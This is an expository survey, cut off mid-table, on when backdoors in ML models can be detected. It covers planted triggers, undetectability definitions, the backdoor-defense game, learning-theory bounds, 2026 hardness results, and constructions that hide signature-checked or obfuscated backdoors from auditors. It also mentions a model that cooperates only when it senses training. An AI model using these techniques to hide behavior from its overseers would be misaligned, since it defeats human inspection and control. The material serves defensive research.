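# How restricted a model class must be before hidden behaviors become detectable

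## What hidden behavior is, and five things detecting it can mean

A hidden behavior is something a trained machine-learning model does on rare inputs that differs from what it does on ordinary ones and that ordinary testing misses. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone planted on purpose and can activate with a secret they keep. The trigger is the input that activates the behavior, or the change that turns a harmless input into one that does. Whether an inspector can find a hidden behavior depends largely on the kind of model. There is little room to hide one in a scoring rule with one weight per feature, but a large neural network can contain behaviors that no feasible amount of testing would find and, under stronger assumptions, that no feasible reading of the weights would find either. Many kinds of model fall between these two, and the practical question is how far a designer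 must restrict a model before inspection begins to work.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard illustration. A bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount and decides whether to approve the loan. The bank tests the classifier on applications it kept out of the training data and finds that the accuracy is as promised. But the company has built in a way to alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it, and the bank's test doesn't reveal this. The alteration can be confined to the lowest digits of the loan amount, so a refused request for $25,000 might be approved if the amount is changed to $25,013.72. The company can then sell this service to customers.

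A trigger can be tied to particular people instead of being a change that works for everyone. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) moves the story to a tax office and adds a version in which the trigger is a name: the model's maker keeps a secret list of favored people, whose returns always pass.

Held-out tests measure average accuracy, and a behavior that almost no natural application triggers barely changes that average. Suppose a classifier takes 20 bits as input and misbehaves on exactly one pattern. A test set of 1,000 random patterns has about a one in a thousand chance of including it. The bank can do better by trying all 1,048,576 patterns, which takes about a second at a million evaluations per second. With 100 bits, there are about 1.27 × 10^30 patterns, and trying them all would take about 40 trillion years even at a billion evaluations per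 second. A billion random tests would include the bad pattern with a probability of about 8 × 10^-22.

A pattern this rare can still be easy to produce for someone who knows it, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show with a checksum. The attacker divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits, one per group. The backdoor activates when the number of non-negative coordinates in each group has the parity (odd or even) given by that group's bit. For any given input, a randomly chosen string matches with probability 2^-n. Yet someone who knows the string can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group, and one further coordinate specifies the decision the attacker wants. Once n reaches 100, testing has almost no chance of finding the backdoor, but anyone who inspects the network's structure can find the checksum there.

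### Terms from complexity theory and cryptography

An attacker who wants to hide something from a reader as well as from a tester needs a problem that the reader cannot solve. Complexity theory measures a problem's difficulty by how the work of solving it grows with its size n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if some fixed power of n bounds its number of steps. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30. In what follows, "efficient" means polynomial time, with coin flips allowed, and auditors are efficient unless the text gives them unlimited time. This convention is crude, because it counts a useless algorithm that takes n^20 steps as efficient, but it makes proofs possible. A probability is "negligible" if it eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p, as the checksum's 2^-n does and 1/n^10 does not.

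A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its value at a randomly chosen input, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that value. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar candidate, and inverting it means factoring the product. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that all cryptographic protocols depend on one-way functions, so a theorem that assumes only that they exist assumes no more than any cryptographic protocol does.

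A pseudorandom function family has one function for each secret key. Anyone with the key can compute its function quickly, but no one else can efficiently distinguish that function from one whose values were chosen at random, even after seeing its values at inputs they choose. If such a function determines which inputs make a model misbehave, past examples of misbehavior don't help someone without the key predict the next one.

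A digital signature scheme generates a secret key for signing any message and a public key that anyone can use to check the signature. No efficient forger can sign a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages of the forger's choice. One-way functions are enough to build both signatures and pseudorandom functions, but the difference between them matters for a backdoor because a signature check can be fully visible without revealing how to pass it.

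### A model class is a set of written models

An auditor receives a model as a file, so a definition of a model class has to describe that file. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a representation class, which is a map that assigns a function to every bit string of a given length. The string is the written model, and the function is what the model computes. In the paper's results on efficient auditors, the string's length grows only polynomially with the length of the model's input. That rules out a complete table of answers, which would hide nothing but need 2^100 rows for 100-bit inputs.

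How a model is written down matters because two files can compute the same function but differ in what a reader can learn from them. Take a model that misbehaves on a single 100-bit pattern s. One file contains s and an instruction to compare the input with it. A second file contains f(s), where f is a one-way function that never sends two inputs to the same value, and an instruction to apply f to the input and compare the result with f(s). The files agree on all 2^100 inputs. Anyone can copy the trigger from the first file, but extracting it from the second requires inverting f.

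Repair, similarly, can depend on more than the function a network computes. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues convert any neural network into another that computes exactly the same function, has one more layer, and is larger by at most a constant factor. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, leaves the new network unchanged, whatever the training objective. So a bank that tries to remove a backdoor with extra training may succeed with one file and fail with another that behaves identically. A restriction on a model class can therefore limit the function (how sharply the output may vary, for instance) or the format (how deep a tree may grow), and the two kinds help an auditor in different ways.

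### Undetectable compared with what

One cannot tell from a single file where it came from, so Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' definitions compare two training procedures. The honest algorithm, Train, draws labelled examples from a data distribution and returns a classifier h. The tampered algorithm, Backdoor, draws from the same distribution and returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. A third algorithm, Activate, takes an input x and the key and returns an input x′ within a fixed distance of x such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), where +1 and −1 are the two possible decisions. All three algorithms run in time polynomial in a number n, called the security parameter.

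Now hand an auditor A one classifier, which came either from Train or from Backdoor, and let A answer 1 or 0. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution and every efficient A, the gap

| Pr[A answers 1 when given h] − Pr[A answers 1 when given h̃] |

is negligible in n. The backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if this holds for every A that can only submit inputs and observe outputs. It is *white-box undetectable* if it holds even when A receives the complete description of the classifier, with every weight and connection. The lecture notes of Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, also give the auditor the training data.

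White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, since an auditor who holds the weights can run the model on any input. A company that hires an outside trainer because it lacks expertise tests whatever model it receives, which is the black-box case, while a company that lacks only computing power specifies the architecture and training procedure and then examines the result closely, which is the white-box case. An attacker who wants to fool the second company cannot leave a recognizable trigger check in the model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses no branch that depends on the secret key. The same arithmetic runs on every input, and the secret lies in how the attacker drew some of the numbers.

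If Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, because an auditor could otherwise tell their models apart by measuring accuracy. Triggers must therefore be vanishingly rare in the data. "Clean" here means only "as Train would have made it", so a model counts as clean even if honest training leaves it with weaknesses.

In practice, honest training does leave exploitable shortcuts in models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-year program run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, in which teams competed to detect planted backdoors. Models often learned shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. False alarms were a major problem throughout, and plain misclassification caused many of them.

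### Five tasks under one name

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean at least five things. They differ in what the auditor has to produce.

| Task | What the auditor must produce | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a backdoored model from a clean one | A verdict on the model, with no suspect input in hand | "This classifier came out of a tampered training run." |
| Finding a trigger | An input, or a change to inputs, that sets off the behavior | "Adding $13.72 to this request turns refusal into approval." |
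| Flagging a trigger when it arrives | A verdict on one particular input | "Hold this application; the approval looks planted." |
| Removing the behavior without locating it | A repaired model, or repaired answers | The low digits stop affecting decisions, and nobody ever learns that they did. |
| Certifying that none exists | A proof that covers every trigger of a stated kind | "No single change to the last four digits gets every refused application approved." |

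Practitioners often do the first of these jobs by doing one of the others. In the TrojAI program, weight analysis looked for statistical anomalies in the parameters. It was fast and worked best on small models with reference sets for comparison, but did much worse on large ones. Trigger inversion worked backward from the model to a candidate trigger and used the result to judge the model. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach of the competition, though it required a lot of computation. We can infer little from its success about backdoors whose triggers no efficient search can find.

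Finding one trigger also doesn't reveal the whole trigger rule, and an attacker with a rich rule can make a new trigger for each one the bank blocks. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studies how a defender can recover the rule when the attacker installs it only through the labels of training examples. If training picks up the rule from m labelled examples, a defender with m such examples can recover it by running the same training. The argument is hard to refute, but it assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers, which access to the weights does not by itself supply.

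Flagging inputs as they arrive gives the auditor a great advantage, because when the trigger comes, the auditor can examine it. Christiano and colleagues chose this task, which they formalize as a game between an attacker and a defender, because judging a model without a particular input to examine can be impossible. Flagging on arrival suits a bank that can hold up a suspicious application, but is of little use to one that must decide today whether to buy the classifier.

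A defense can remove hidden behavior without locating it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to handwashing, which works whether or not the germs are visible. Their simplest example is a program P that adds numbers modulo n and gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute x + y, pick a random u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, and then use P again to add the two results, which cancels u. Each of the three calls goes wrong about 15 percent of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45 percent of the time, and a majority vote over many random choices of u drives the error toward zero. The method doesn't need to find the bad inputs because an addition can be replaced with several additions on random inputs. For machine learning, they prove comparable guarantees when the true labels lie close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain other structured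 functions, however malicious the model is.

Without such structure, removal is trial and error. Several TrojAI teams retrained or pruned models blindly, and one trained the network on randomly labelled data to erase its task, then retrained it on a small clean set. These methods reduced the threat, usually with some loss of ordinary accuracy, but Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved.

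Certification is the most demanding of the five. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, verify that no trigger within a given limit, such as a maximum size, reaches a given success rate. Their method certified most of the clean networks they tried, but the general problem is very hard. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and triggers whose entries come from a fixed finite set. Checking robustness means determining whether every small change to an input leaves the decision unchanged. Checking for a backdoor nests one search inside another, because it means determining whether some trigger works on every input in a given set. Wurm proves that the backdoor problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy,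 a series of complexity classes, which puts it one level above robustness. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most theorists doubt, no polynomial number of robustness checks can settle it. This result concerns the worst networks in the class, and many individual networks may be easy to check. Cryptographic undetectability concerns the typical output of one particular attack, and neither result implies the other.

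A class can therefore make one task easy and another infeasible, sometimes within a single model. If a valid digital signature on an application controls a classifier's output, an auditor with the weights can see the signature check and run it on each arriving application, but cannot produce a trigger without forging a signature. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor for deep networks with a fixed random first layer. It lets its owner shift any input by a secret amount and get nearly the same output. Tampered and untampered networks follow almost the same probability distribution, so even an auditor with unlimited time can barely tell them apart. Such an auditor could still find the secret shift by exhaustive search, but this would not prove tampering, because untampered networks of this design also contain pairs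 of inputs related by such a shift. Efficient algorithms cannot find these pairs in either kind of network.

Any claim that a class "can be audited" thus needs a task attached. One task, flagging on arrival, turns out to be closely tied to learning a class from examples, and that connection comes before the ten classes themselves. The classes run roughly from the freest to the most restricted:

1. unrestricted networks and circuits
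2. shallow circuits and transformers
3. networks with random features
4. one-hidden-layer networks with trained weights
5. Lipschitz, smooth and monotone models, which limit how the output may vary with the input
6. low-degree polynomials and constant-depth logic circuits
7. decision trees, decision diagrams and tree ensembles
8. linear and sparse linear models
9. models built to be interpretable
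10. formulas and programs in place of weights

The order is only approximate because the restrictions differ in kind. A smooth network can still have billions of weights, and a readable twenty-line program can still compute a one-way function.

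## How learning a model class relates to defending it

A backdoored model agrees with some clean model on almost every input. An auditor who could rebuild the clean model from ordinary examples could check a suspicious input by comparing the two models' outputs, without understanding how the backdoor works. Christiano and colleagues formalize this idea as a game.

### The game, move by move

The game concerns a representation class F of classifiers that map n-bit inputs to 0 or 1. A small number ε, called the rarity, limits how often a backdoored function may differ from the original. The defender commits to a detection algorithm, which the attacker knows.

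1. The attacker picks a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f in F.
2. A random draw from D produces the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and picks a backdoored function f*, also in F. The two functions must disagree at x*, but a random input from D may land on a disagreement with probability at most ε.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: either f with a fresh random input x, or f* with x*.
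5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, and also wins if f* breaks the rule in move 3. The defender sees the written function and the input, and can also draw inputs from D labelled by the function under suspicion. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection algorithm wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers with unlimited computing power. A confidence of one half is no better than guessing.

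Christiano and colleagues use indicator functions to show that the order of the first three moves is essential. For each n-bit string a, the indicator function of a outputs 1 on a and 0 on every other string. Suppose D is uniform and the attacker starts with the indicator of a. The random trigger x* is almost certainly a different string, where the original function outputs 0, so the backdoored function must output 1 there. The only function in the class that does this is the indicator of x*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the output is 1 and will almost never be wrong.

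Now suppose the attacker sees x* before choosing f. The attacker takes the indicator of x* as the original function and the indicator of a random string b as the backdoored one. These differ only at x* and b. A defender who receives the backdoored pair sees the indicator of a random string and an unrelated random input, which is also what a clean pair contains. No algorithm can therefore do better than random guessing, even though the class is very simple. In effect, the backdoor removes an irregularity that the original function already had at x*. Letting the attacker choose the trigger would have the same result, since an attacker who started with the indicator of a could choose a as the trigger.

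This requirement leaves out some attacks that a bank or a tax office would worry about. If a model's maker keeps a secret list of favored people, the maker has chosen the triggers, and the guarantee applies only if those people are effectively random draws from the population. Behavior that nobody planted doesn't fit the game well either. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that learned to cooperate only when subtle cues suggest it is in training, and they acknowledge that the trigger need not be random in that case. They also find defenses based on relearning unsatisfying for such a model, because a similar learning process produced the behavior.

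### Unlimited computation: the VC dimension decides

If the defender has unlimited time, the VC dimension of a class largely determines how well it can be defended. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class's members can label in every possible way. Indicator functions have VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two different inputs. Linear scoring rules with k features and an adjustable threshold have VC dimension k + 1.

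For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence any defender can reach is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ(d·ε) stands for d·ε times a factor that stays between two positive constants as d grows. Confidence approaches 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d.

To see why no defender can do better, take d inputs that the class can label in every way. Let D give d − 1 of them probability ε each and the last one the remaining probability, and let the attacker pick the original labels at random. With probability (d − 1)ε, the trigger is one of the rare inputs. The attacker then flips its label and leaves the others alone, which the class always allows. Random labels are still random after one is flipped, so the defender can only guess and loses half of these rounds.

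The defense that matches this limit relearns the function from a small random sample, predicts the label of the suspicious input, and repeats this with fresh samples. The defender rejects if most predictions contradict the suspect function's label. If the sample is too large, it will probably include an input on which f and f* disagree, and the bad label could carry the backdoor into the relearned function. If it is too small, it may not contain enough information to predict the label. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed in 1994 that m − 1 examples are enough to predict the label of another random input with an error rate of at most d/m. Christiano and colleagues set m just above 1/(5ε), which gives each sample at most a one-in-five chance of containing a disagreement.

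A linear rule with 999 features has a VC dimension d of 1,000. If the rarity is one in ten million, m is about 2 million and the prediction error d/m is one in 2,000.

With the clean pair, one prediction in 2,000 is wrong on average. The votes all concern the same input, so the errors may cluster on a few difficult inputs. But at most one input in 1,000 can have at least half its votes wrong, so false alarms occur at most 0.1 percent of the time.

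With the backdoored pair, the majority can be wrong only if either contaminated samples or ordinary prediction errors alone spoil at least a quarter of the votes. On average, at most a fifth of the samples are contaminated. Since the samples are independent, the chance that contamination reaches a quarter of r votes is at most e^(−r/200), or about one in 22,000 for 2,000 votes. The chance that ordinary prediction errors spoil a quarter of the votes is at most 0.2 percent. The defender faces each pair with equal probability, so the overall failure rate is the average of the rates for the two pairs, about 0.15 percent.

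In general, this argument limits failures to about 15·d·ε. For the same class, it guarantees a confidence of about 98.5 percent at a rarity of one in a million, 85 percent at one in a hundred thousand, and only 50 percent at one in 30,000. Rarity therefore helps the defender here, because a backdoor that acts less often is easier to flag when a triggering input arrives, even though it is harder to find by testing. Even against a backdoor that affects one input in 2^100, the defender can use the same 2 million examples per vote, since a rarer backdoor also satisfies the looser limit.

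In this setting, the obstacle to defending a large model is the computing time that relearning takes, not the number of weights. If each member of a class can be written in R bits, the class has at most 2^R members, so its VC dimension is at most R. For networks with a billion 16-bit weights, that limit is 16 billion, and the failure bound falls below 1 percent once ε is below about 4 × 10^-14. A backdoor tied to a single pattern of 100 random bits is far rarer, at about 8 × 10^-31.

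Relearning smooths away a function's peculiarities, and Christiano and colleagues analyze another way to do this that involves no learning. The defender picks a random function h from the class, giving exponentially less weight to functions that disagree more often with the suspect one, and checks whether h assigns the suspicious input the same label. The weighting must be broad enough that the original function f and its backdoored version f* give nearly the same distribution over h, but narrow enough that h is still accurate. With a suitable starting distribution over the class, this defense's failure rate is higher than relearning's by only a logarithmic factor.

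### Efficient learning gives efficient defense

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time because it searches over orientations of a graph's edges. To study defenders with realistic limits on computation, Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ), a detection algorithm running in time polynomial in n and 1/δ wins with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit on ε is necessary because even a defender with unlimited computation fails when d·ε is large.

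The corresponding notion in learning theory is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An efficient PAC learner receives random labelled examples of an unknown function in the class, along with a maximum error rate and a maximum probability of failure. It must run in polynomial time and produce a hypothesis within that error rate, except with at most the allowed probability of failure. This must hold for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs.

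Any efficient PAC learner can replace the slow predictor in the voting defense. If its error and failure probability tolerances are both δ/12, its prediction on a random input is wrong with probability at most δ/6. As in the worked example, prediction errors lower the defender's confidence by at most three times that, or δ/2. With just over 200·ln(1/δ) votes, contaminated samples lower it by at most another δ/2, so 99 percent confidence takes 922 votes. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, without any unproven assumption.

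The learner's hypothesis can come from outside the class as long as it is quick to evaluate, so a defender can check a model of one kind by training a model of another kind. Many positive results in learning theory therefore give defenses with no further work, including defenses for several of the restricted classes.

A defendable class need not be efficiently learnable, at least in the random oracle model, where every program can consult one shared function whose values are uniformly random. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of 2^n functions, each taking its outputs from places in the oracle that no other function uses. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal backdoored function f*, and a defender who accepts everything wins. No polynomial-time learner can succeed, because a typical function in the class disagrees with every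 hypothesis such a learner could output on about half of all inputs.

A defense that works only because attack is impossible is a weak example. A stronger one uses a class in which each file specifies a random-looking function, one special input and the value to output on that input. An attacker can always plant a backdoor in this class, but the defender can read the special input in the file and compare it with the input that has just arrived. Learning remains as hard as before. The defender succeeds by looking at how the function computes its answer. Small decision trees, a much more natural class, also allow this kind of defense.

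Real computers have no random oracle, and a fixed table of random values to replace it would be exponentially large. The obvious substitute is a pseudorandom function, and Christiano and colleagues conjecture that if one-way functions exist, some class of efficiently computable functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. However, two keys of a pseudorandom function might yield nearly the same function, which would again let the attacker insert a backdoor within the rules. They suspect this problem may not be hard to overcome. Finding a natural class with the same property looks harder, and they regard it as a central challenge for further research.

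### If one-way functions do not exist

Proofs that a class cannot be defended efficiently need unproven assumptions. If P equaled NP, an efficient learner could find a small circuit that fits any set of examples, so polynomial-size circuits would be learnable and therefore defendable. Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. iO is a way of rewriting programs so that no one can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behavior.

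Whether typical functions, and not only the worst ones, are hard to learn depends on whether one-way functions exist. If they exist, so do pseudorandom functions, which no efficient learner can predict from examples. Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that if one-way functions do not exist, then for any efficient random process that generates strings, an efficient algorithm can read the beginning of a string and sample a continuation with nearly the right probabilities, at least for infinitely many string lengths. The algorithm runs the process backward, from the beginning of the string to random choices that could have produced it, which a one-way function would prevent.

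This gives a way to learn functions. Suppose the process picks a function at random and then writes a string of inputs, each followed by its label. An algorithm that continues the string after a new input predicts that input's label. So if a model's maker uses any efficient procedure to draw the clean function, an auditor could learn that function on average, and relearning with a majority vote would flag random triggers. The game is more demanding, because the attacker can choose the worst function in the class and the worst distribution. Without one-way functions, there would therefore be far fewer ways to hide a trigger, but it doesn't follow that every class would be efficiently defendable.

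The survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) compares five learning tasks of decreasing strength, from predicting the continuation of any efficiently generated sequence down to a weak form of PAC learning. It places them within Impagliazzo's five worlds, which are scenarios for how hard computational problems might be. Nobody knows which scenario is true. In one of them, Pessiland, some problems are hard even on typical instances, but one-way functions do not exist, so no one can use that hardness to hide anything.

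Goldberg and colleagues also discuss learners who receive the code that generates their labelled examples, and connect that advantage to inverting one-way functions. An auditor with a model's weights and a supply of ordinary inputs has much the same advantage. The auditor's task is unusual, though, because the model already predicts nearly every label correctly, and only the suspicious input's label is in doubt.

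### The hardness assumptions in late 2026

Results about hidden behavior do not all depend on the same assumption, so a breakthrough against one problem may leave most of them untouched.

| Assumption | Results on hidden behavior that depend on it |
|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Black-box undetectable backdoors that a digital signature controls; the conjectured class that is defendable but not learnable |
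| One-way functions and iO exist | Polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable |
| Learning with errors and its continuous version are hard | The white-box undetectable backdoor for networks with random features |
| The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse | No polynomial number of robustness checks settles Wurm's backdoor problem |
| None | Random testing almost never hits one bad pattern among 2^100; even an auditor with unlimited time can barely tell Bogdanov and colleagues' tampered networks from untampered ones |

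The exponential time hypothesis, long a standard assumption in complexity theory, was refuted in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Under the hypothesis, solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. OpenAI announced the refutation on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n. An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input, and the proof is written in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify.

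Nothing in the table depends on this hypothesis. Its failure doesn't imply that 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, and it doesn't rule out one-way functions. It does remove the support for finer lower bounds, such as a proof that some task on a restricted model class takes at least n^(log n) steps unless the hypothesis fails. Szeider (2026) observes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the refutation makes the premise of every such bound false. The bounds may still be true, but they need new proofs. Nothing changes for a practicing auditor because, by Szeider's calculation, OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

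Lattice problems matter more for hidden behavior, because the security of the white-box undetectable backdoor for random features depends on one called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). In the original version, learning with errors (LWE), someone picks a secret list of n numbers and publishes many linear equations about it, each off by a small random amount. The task is to recover the list, which Gaussian elimination would do quickly if the equations had no errors. CLWE uses real-valued equations instead.

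In August 2026, Simon's *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* proposed an algorithm that would have solved LWE efficiently on a quantum computer. The cryptographer Chris Peikert explains the background in Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026). Quantum computers are good at finding a hidden shift among the rotations of an enormous regular polygon, and Shor's factoring algorithm depends on that ability. The dihedral problem adds reflections, which seem to destroy the advantage. Because known methods convert lattice problems such as LWE into dihedral ones, a fast algorithm for the dihedral problem would also solve those lattice problems quickly.

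Less than two weeks later, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* that Simon's algorithm cannot work. Each quantum sample comes with known numerical labels, and the algorithm would behave almost identically if it used only the most significant third of them. They prove that an algorithm of this type can't guess even the last bit of the secret noticeably better than chance. Their proof covers a much broader family of algorithms, so fixing Simon's analysis would not make the method work. Simon revised the paper on October 8, but the proof still stood on October 11, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

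If the algorithm had worked, it would have weakened the guarantee that the random-features backdoor stays hidden from auditors with large quantum computers. Signature-based backdoors would have survived, because signatures don't require lattices.

A second quantum attack, which Anthropic shared with cryptographers in November, holds up but applies to other lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, distinguishes structured lattices, whose algebraic regularity makes encryption faster, from generic ones, which lack it. For some structured lattices, the attack needs about n^(log n) steps, slightly more than polynomial, and becomes useful only at sizes far beyond the 256 to 1,024 in current standards. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers,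 the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest standard settings.

The random-features backdoor uses CLWE without any such structure, so this attack doesn't apply to it. CIRG also reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure. It is weaker than a proof, but confidence in lattice assumptions has always depended on failed attempts to break them.

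Classical algorithms have also improved slightly. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) solves the decision version of unstructured LWE in about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. The decision version asks only whether the equations were generated from a secret. The divisor ln ln n is only about 2.6 when n is a million, and the algorithm needs either unusually small errors or an unusually large modulus (the number at which the arithmetic wraps around). For structured versions of LWE, *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives an attack from the mathematics behind the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. This attack also has no practical use at any realistic size.

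Such speedups are too small to help a polynomial-time auditor. They don't obviously threaten iO either. Its known constructions assume that certain problems resist attacks of 2^(n^c) steps for some c below 1, and an algorithm that only divides the exponent by a slowly growing factor takes longer than that.

One advance of 2026 points toward hardness. The closest vector problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a given target, and an approximate solution may be farther away than the nearest point by some allowed factor. As Peikert recounts, researchers had known since the 1990s that this is NP-hard for factors that grow more slowly than any power of the dimension n. In August, OpenAI proved it for a factor of n^(1/400), and within days others working with AI models pushed the factor arbitrarily close to √n. Cryptography relies on related problems with larger factors, around n or n^1.5.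 NP-hardness probably cannot extend that far, because NP-hardness of the closest vector problem at a factor of √n would already collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

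## Unrestricted networks and circuits

A model class limited only to polynomial size contains every function that an efficient program can compute. It makes little difference whether the models are neural networks or Boolean circuits, which are built from AND, OR and NOT gates. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a network of simple threshold units can compute whatever a circuit computes, at the same depth, if each gate in the circuit has a bounded number of inputs. A circuit can also approximate a network to any precision. An attacker can therefore build any cryptographic algorithm into a model of this class. Building in signature verification is enough to defeat every auditor who can only run the model.

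### A signature check inside the model

The attacker starts with any classifier h and reads each input as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y, and n further bits σ. The attacker then generates a key pair for a digital signature scheme and delivers the classifier

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To force a decision, the attacker sets y to the desired decision, signs (w, y) with the secret key, and replaces σ with the signature. This changes at most n + 1 bits and leaves w unchanged.

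The classifiers h and h̃ can differ only on an input that carries a valid signature. Anyone who finds such an input without the secret key has forged a signature. The weights of h̃ don't help, because they contain only the public key. An efficient auditor who can only run the model therefore gets h's answer to every query, except with negligible probability. This makes the backdoor black-box undetectable however h was trained, assuming only that one-way functions exist.

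The signature also fixes a weakness of the checksum backdoor, which is that anyone with enough altered applications can work out its secret string. A signature is valid only for the content it signs, so a bank that has caught a thousand altered applications still can't produce another. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

However, the input must have room for the signature. Common signatures are hundreds of bits long, whereas the last four digits of a loan amount can take only 10,000 values, and an auditor could try them all. An image or a long document has much more room.

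An auditor who reads the weights has a better chance of finding the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check, and they accept that someone with the model may discover it. Signature verification has no purpose in a loan classifier. An auditor who recognizes the check can run it on each arriving application, or remove it and recover h, but still can't produce a trigger.

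The check need not stand out, though. With certain lattice-based signatures, verification fits into four layers, so adding the check to a network with at least four layers makes it no deeper. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect such a network to look more like a naturally trained one, but they could not prove that it is undetectable. The check also usually survives further training. On any input without a valid signature, its output stays at zero under small changes to its weights, so gradient descent does not adjust them.

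### Hiding the check takes more than obfuscation

Scrambling the model with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is not guaranteed to hide the check from someone reading the model. iO's guarantee covers only pairs of programs that behave identically on every input, and the classifiers h and h̃ behave differently on signed inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues pointed this out in 2022.

Later constructions avoid the problem by using an intermediate program. This program behaves exactly like the clean one, so iO makes the two look alike. It differs from the backdoored program only in a detail that no one can recognize without a secret. Christiano and colleagues use this idea to defeat an auditor who flags triggers as they arrive.

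The secret is the key of a puncturable pseudorandom function. The owner of an ordinary key K can make a second key, punctured at a point x*, that computes the function correctly everywhere except at x*. The true value at x* looks random to someone who has only the punctured key.

The classic construction of pseudorandom functions, by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, allows puncturing. It uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. The key is the seed at the root of a binary tree, and the generator turns each seed into two new ones, one per branch. The bits of an input select a path down the tree, and the seed at the end of the path is the function's value. To puncture the key at the input 011, its owner gives out only the seeds at the nodes 1, 00 and 010. Anyone with those seeds can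 compute the function on every three-bit input except 011. For 100-bit inputs, a punctured key consists of 100 seeds.

### Why circuits are not efficiently defendable

In the defendability game, the attacker makes all n-bit inputs equally likely and picks a random key K. The original function f is an obfuscated program that uses K to compute one pseudorandom bit from each input. After the trigger x* is drawn at random, the attacker writes a second program that uses a copy of K punctured at x* to compute the same bit as f on every other input. At x*, the program outputs a stored bit, the opposite of f(x*). The obfuscated version of this program is the backdoored function f*, which differs from f on one of the 2^n inputs.

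The defender has to distinguish f with a fresh random input from f* with x*. The proof connects these pairs through an intermediate function g, an obfuscated program that stores the punctured key and the correct bit for x*.

| From | To | Why no efficient defender notices the change |
|---|---|---|
| f with a fresh input | f with x* | Both inputs are random and independent of f. This step needs no assumption. |
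| f with x* | g with x* | The two programs behave identically, so iO makes them look alike. |
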